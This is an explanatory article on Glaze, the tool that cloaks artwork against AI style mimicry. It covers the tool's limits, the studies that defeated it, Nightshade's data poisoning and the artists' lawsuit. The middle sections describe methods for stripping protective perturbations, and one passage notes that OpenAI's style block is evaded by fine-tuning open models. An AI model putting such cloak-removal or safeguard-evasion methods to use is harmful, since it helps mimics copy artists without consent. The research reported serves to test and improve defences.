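The lab always described Glaze as a stopgap. Shan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they hoped it would give artists some protection "while longer term (legal, regulatory) efforts take hold", because legal action can take years and is hard to enforce internationally. In June 2024, fifteen months after the release, outside researchers published ways to defeat Glaze 1.1.1. The artists' lawsuit against the companies behind the image generators still has no trial date.

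### The limits the lab admits

The largest gap in Glaze's protection is work that was online before the tool existed. This matters most for established artists, whose styles have usually settled, because a mimic can train on their old pictures alone. Artists whose styles have changed may care less about their old work. In the lab's first survey, more than 81% of artists said their style had changed over their careers, and half of those were less concerned about theft of their outdated styles.

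The Glaze Project also warns that cloaks are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. Glaze does little to protect styles that a base model (the general model before fine-tuning) can already imitate well, and the project gives impressionism, Van Gogh and popular kinds of anime as examples. An illustrator who draws in a common anime style may therefore get a more visible cloak and less protection.

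The lab also says a future technique could defeat today's cloaks. Artists can run a new version of Glaze on their own files, but they cannot take back the copies other people have already saved.

### The first attacks

Shan and colleagues began by attacking Glaze themselves, using the work of 13 artists and assuming a mimic who knew exactly how the program worked. Altering the cloaked pictures before training lowered artist-rated protection success to 87.4% at worst, and trying to repair the damage afterwards lowered it to 85.3%. When they trained a model to counteract the cloaks, it stayed above 88.7%. They also built a detector that would let a mimic throw out cloaked pictures, but it missed nearly half of them, and over a third of the pictures it flagged were not cloaked. Glaze also worked against Scenario, a commercial service that trains models on a customer's pictures, with a rating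 above 92%.

Many of these countermeasures failed because they ruined the imitation, and raters counted a ruined imitation as a success for Glaze. Glaze's high scores therefore depended partly on how good image-repair tools were in early 2023.

Several outside groups tried to break Glaze in its first three months, and the lab described the two most serious attempts. One used PEZ, a method that can imitate an artist from a single picture. In the lab's example, PEZ failed on the cloaked version of Ortiz's *Musa Victoriosa*. The other attempt tried to filter the cloak out of the image. The lab trained a model on the filtered pictures and reported that Glaze still worked. For both attempts, the lab gave sample images but no artist ratings.

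*IMPRESS* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) posed a more serious challenge. The researchers could not get Glaze's private code, so they rebuilt the program from the April 2023 version of the Glaze paper and tried to remove the cloaks from pictures. They fine-tuned models on 24 WikiArt works by each painter and classified the imitations by genre with CLIP, an image-and-text model that the Glaze lab had also used. The painter's genre was among CLIP's top three predictions for 90.8% of imitations made from uncloaked pictures, about 42% of those made from cloaked pictures, and 87.0% of those made from cloaked pictures treated with IMPRESS. After the researchers modified their copy of Glaze to resist the attack, the last figure was still about 82%.

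In December, the lab answered with *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which objected that famous dead painters are the wrong test because the base model already knows their styles. When the lab ran IMPRESS on work by Ortiz and Van Deun, the imitations were covered in visible flaws. IMPRESS also did badly on smooth, realistic painting, and it blurred pictures even when they had no cloak. The lab also objected to the use of CLIP, which overlooks poor image quality. It had stopped relying on CLIP itself for that reason in October, with version 1.1 of Glaze.

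These are good objections, though the lab had used both historical painters and CLIP in its own evaluation. The lab's reply also relies on a few images that readers have to judge. IMPRESS showed that a cloak could be weakened, but not that a mimic could use the method to copy a living artist well.

### The study that broke version 1.1.1

*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) answered most of those objections. The team, from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, tested the real Windows app, version 1.1.1, set for maximum protection, along with two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They cloaked 18 pictures by each of five historical and five contemporary artists, then tried four ways of getting round the cloaks, mostly with ordinary tools that were available before Glaze came out.

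The researchers showed people pairs of imitations, one made from an artist's cloaked pictures and one from the same artist's unprotected pictures. They asked some people which imitation was of higher quality and others which matched the artist's style better. People would choose the imitation made from cloaked pictures half the time if cloaking made no difference, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

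With the most effective method, the median across the ten artists was about 40%. Contemporary artists did no better than historical ones (43.5% against 42.2%, averaged over the three tools), so the lab's main objection to IMPRESS did not apply here. Even when the researchers did not try to defeat Glaze, people preferred the imitation from cloaked work 30% of the time. Hönig and colleagues calculated that the lab's results implied 10% at most. They attributed the gap to small differences between the lab's fine-tuning software and their own, a standard public script, and artists cannot control which script a mimic uses.

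When the researchers took the best of the four methods for each picture, the results for most artists were at least as good as those from unprotected work. This comparison somewhat favors the attack, since the unprotected side had only one try, but a real mimic can also try several methods and keep the best picture. Protection varied widely between artists and was strongest for those the model imitated poorly even without protection.

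The judges were paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, because most of the artists the team approached were reluctant to join a study exposing the tools' limits. This is a real weakness, because crowdworkers may miss faults in an imitation that a painter would spot. In the later study by Ha and colleagues, crowdworkers were much worse than artists at telling human work from AI images. Hönig and colleagues reply that ordinary people are potential customers, and an artist can lose a commission to a copy that satisfies them. A few artists also acknowledged that the methods worked on their own styles.

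### Glaze 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2

Glaze 2.0 appeared after the user study ended. VentureBeat reported that it cloaked pictures 50% to 500% faster, depending on the computer, and the lab said the new version also made cloaks less obvious on flat colours. Hönig and colleagues tested their methods on Glaze 2.0 and found that it did not stop those methods either.

The researchers sent their findings to the lab before publishing. The Glaze Project thanked them and confirmed that their strongest method had a significant effect on version 1 of Glaze and some effect on 2.0. It argued that the method removes an artist's detail along with the cloak, which spoils faces, textured work and high-contrast pictures. Art with clear colours and smooth surfaces, especially cartoons and anime, has less detail to lose and is more vulnerable to the attack. The lab had first tested its own reconstruction of the attack,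 but after the researchers shared their code, it acknowledged that their version produced better pictures.

The lab released Glaze 2.1 with "short term tweaks" against the attack and said it planned a stronger update later. Version 2.2 does not appear to be that update, since Shan and colleagues mention only its support for newer graphics cards. The lab has published sample images as evidence for 2.1, but not a new survey of artists like the one behind the original 93.3%.

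### LightShed and newer image models

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, presented a program that learns from examples to recognise and remove cloaks. They tested it on several tools, including Glaze and Nightshade, the second program from Zhao's lab. Its best-known result, detecting 99.98% of treated pictures, is for Nightshade rather than Glaze, but the researchers describe the weaknesses as common to both. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster works, announced that neither tool could reliably stop AI models from training on artists' work. Her co-author Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi called the research "a chance to co-evolve defenses".

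The Glaze site lists only two known attacks, IMPRESS and the one by Hönig and colleagues. That list may be older than LightShed, which came out a year after the lab's explanation of version 2.1.

LightShed may be less general than it first seemed. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (2026), Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues tested it on pictures protected with Mist. More than 85% of the time, people preferred images made from unprotected pictures to images made from pictures LightShed had cleaned, so the cleaning had not worked.

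But the rest of that paper is bad news for every tool of this kind. Pleimling and colleagues defeated six protection schemes with general-purpose image models, including FLUX and the one in OpenAI's GPT-4o, without adapting the models to any particular scheme. Larger and newer models did better. The researchers also tried to strengthen two of the schemes, but only 17% of the pictures survived the attack in one case, and the attack still worked in the other.

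None of the six schemes was Glaze. The paper's tests of style mimicry used Mist, and the 21 people who judged the results looked at pictures of cats, which is very different from judging whether a model has captured Ortiz's brushwork. Still, Mist and Glaze both mislead the part of the model that turns a picture into numbers, so there is little reason to expect Glaze to be immune. The 2023 ratings also depended on image-repair tools being poor, and those tools have become much better.

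### Is weak protection worse than none?

Hönig and colleagues say these tools give artists "a false sense of security", and the LightShed team used almost the same words in TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025). An artist who trusts a broken cloak may post work they would otherwise have kept offline, and end up worse off than with no tool. The cloak also lowers the quality of their images, and they cannot check how vulnerable their own style is.

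The Glaze Project argues that an imperfect tool is better than none. It compares Glaze to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though people keep finding ways past them. It says that artists are losing work now, and that most of them understand they will need to update the program and cloak their pictures again.

Glaze could protect many artists even though it can't stop a determined expert, because someone who wants a free imitation of an illustrator may give up, or pick another victim, if the first attempt looks wrong. But Hönig and colleagues found that getting around the protection takes little extra effort, and sometimes none. Nobody seems to have measured how often real mimics come across cloaked work or what they do next, so how much Glaze deters them is a guess.

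The comparison with spam filters is also limited because an updated filter protects the next day's inbox, but an updated cloak does nothing for a picture that someone saved last year. But an artist who kept a commission in 2023 because a mimic gave up still earned that money, even if the same cloak is useless today.

Whether false security does harm depends on what an artist would have done without Glaze. Many artists have to keep posting their work. For them, a weak cloak slightly lowers image quality and takes some computing time, but it may help. False security could harm artists who would otherwise have held their work back, and the lab's survey suggests that this group is not small.

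It therefore matters what the lab tells artists. Shan and colleagues say they have warned users repeatedly, on the website, on Twitter and by email, that Glaze is not permanent. But on the page that lists those warnings, the team also assures readers that several everyday image edits do not break Glaze. That is too confident after the 2024 study, which found that even simple processing significantly weakened version 1.1.1.

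### Nightshade

The lab released Nightshade in early 2024 as a collective counterpart to Glaze, which protects one artist's style. Nightshade alters pictures so that a model trained on enough of them learns to mistake ordinary things for others, such as a cat for a chair. The lab hoped to damage the data sets of companies that train on art without consent. Chicago magazine reported more than two million downloads of Nightshade by March 2025.

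### The class action

Ortiz, Sarah Andersen and Kelly McKernan sued in January 2023, two months before Glaze came out. Over 51% of the artists in the lab's survey were interested in measures such as joining a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of a larger group.

The three artists object to companies using their work to train image generators without permission. They first sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt, and later added Runway, which had helped develop Stable Diffusion. In the original complaint, they alleged copyright infringement, unfair competition, breach of DeviantArt's terms of service, and violations of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) and of their right to control the commercial use of their names.

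Judge William Orrick of the federal court in northern California dismissed most of the complaint in October 2023 but allowed the artists to amend it. He let Andersen's claim of direct copyright infringement against Stability AI go ahead. In August 2024 he allowed the copyright claims in the amended complaint to proceed and dismissed those under the DMCA. He has not decided whether the companies broke the law.

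According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the case now consists of copyright claims against all four companies and claims against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, which also covers false endorsement. On 28 September 2026 Orrick granted the artists' request for more time, over Stability AI's opposition. This was the second such delay of the year, and he wrote that he did not expect to grant another. The next major hearing, on 29 September 2027, more than four and a half years after the artists sued, will address whether they can represent a class and whether either side should win without a trial.

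Film studios are also suing Midjourney, and on 29 September 2026 a magistrate judge approved an agreement under which the company must hand over all the images and videos it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its model. Artists have wanted this kind of data since the 2022 town hall. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that the data will go into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, so artists will not be able to search it for their own pictures.

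### Training, copyright and style

AI developers argue that training is fair use, a rule in US law that permits some uses of copyrighted work without the owner's consent. Courts consider, among other things, the purpose of the use and whether it harms the market for the original. The developers say a model learns general patterns from millions of pictures and then makes new images, much as a student learns by looking at paintings. The artists answer that models, unlike students, flood the market with substitutes under the painter's name.

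AI developers have had some success in court over books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training the company's AI on books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that the deal has received final approval. In a separate case over song lyrics, another California judge called the company's fair-use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Neither case settles whether training on images is fair use.

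Style is a harder problem for the artists, because copyright protects a particular picture but not the way it was painted. When people used ChatGPT to produce Studio Ghibli lookalikes in March 2025, legal analysts pointed out that the studio would have limited options for this reason. The rule has good grounds, since artists have always learned from one another, and artists who owned a style could sue other painters as well as AI companies. OpenAI announced that it would block some requests for the styles of living artists, but, as with Rutkowski's name, people can get round such a block by fine-tuning an open model.

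Some creative professionals are happy to use the generators. Jordan Hetzer, a New York graphic designer and art director, told Chicago magazine that he regularly uses Midjourney and feels no conflict about it. "These are aesthetics that aren't anybody's," he said. He thinks a designer can either rip someone off or develop an influence into something new. In minutes, he can get ideas from the software that a junior designer would once have drafted, which saves him time but is also what younger artists fear.

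The artists could therefore win their case and still lack a right to their styles. A ruling that training requires permission would help them indirectly, because developers have to copy pictures to train a model on them. But the ruling would be much harder to enforce against an anonymous hobbyist than against Midjourney, and hobbyists with fine-tuned models are the mimics Glaze was built to stop.

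Copyright law might also help Glaze itself. In their reply to IMPRESS, Shan, Wu and colleagues pointed to Section 1201 of US copyright law, which forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to a protected work. If a cloak counts as such a measure, removing it could be illegal however easy it is. The lab presented this as an open question. A court may not accept that a cloak controls access to a picture, since anyone can look at the cloaked version. More modestly, the lab suggested that cloaking a picture probably counts as a clear statement that the artist does not want it used for training, and that a cloak that no longer works against a model could still serve as evidence of that refusal.
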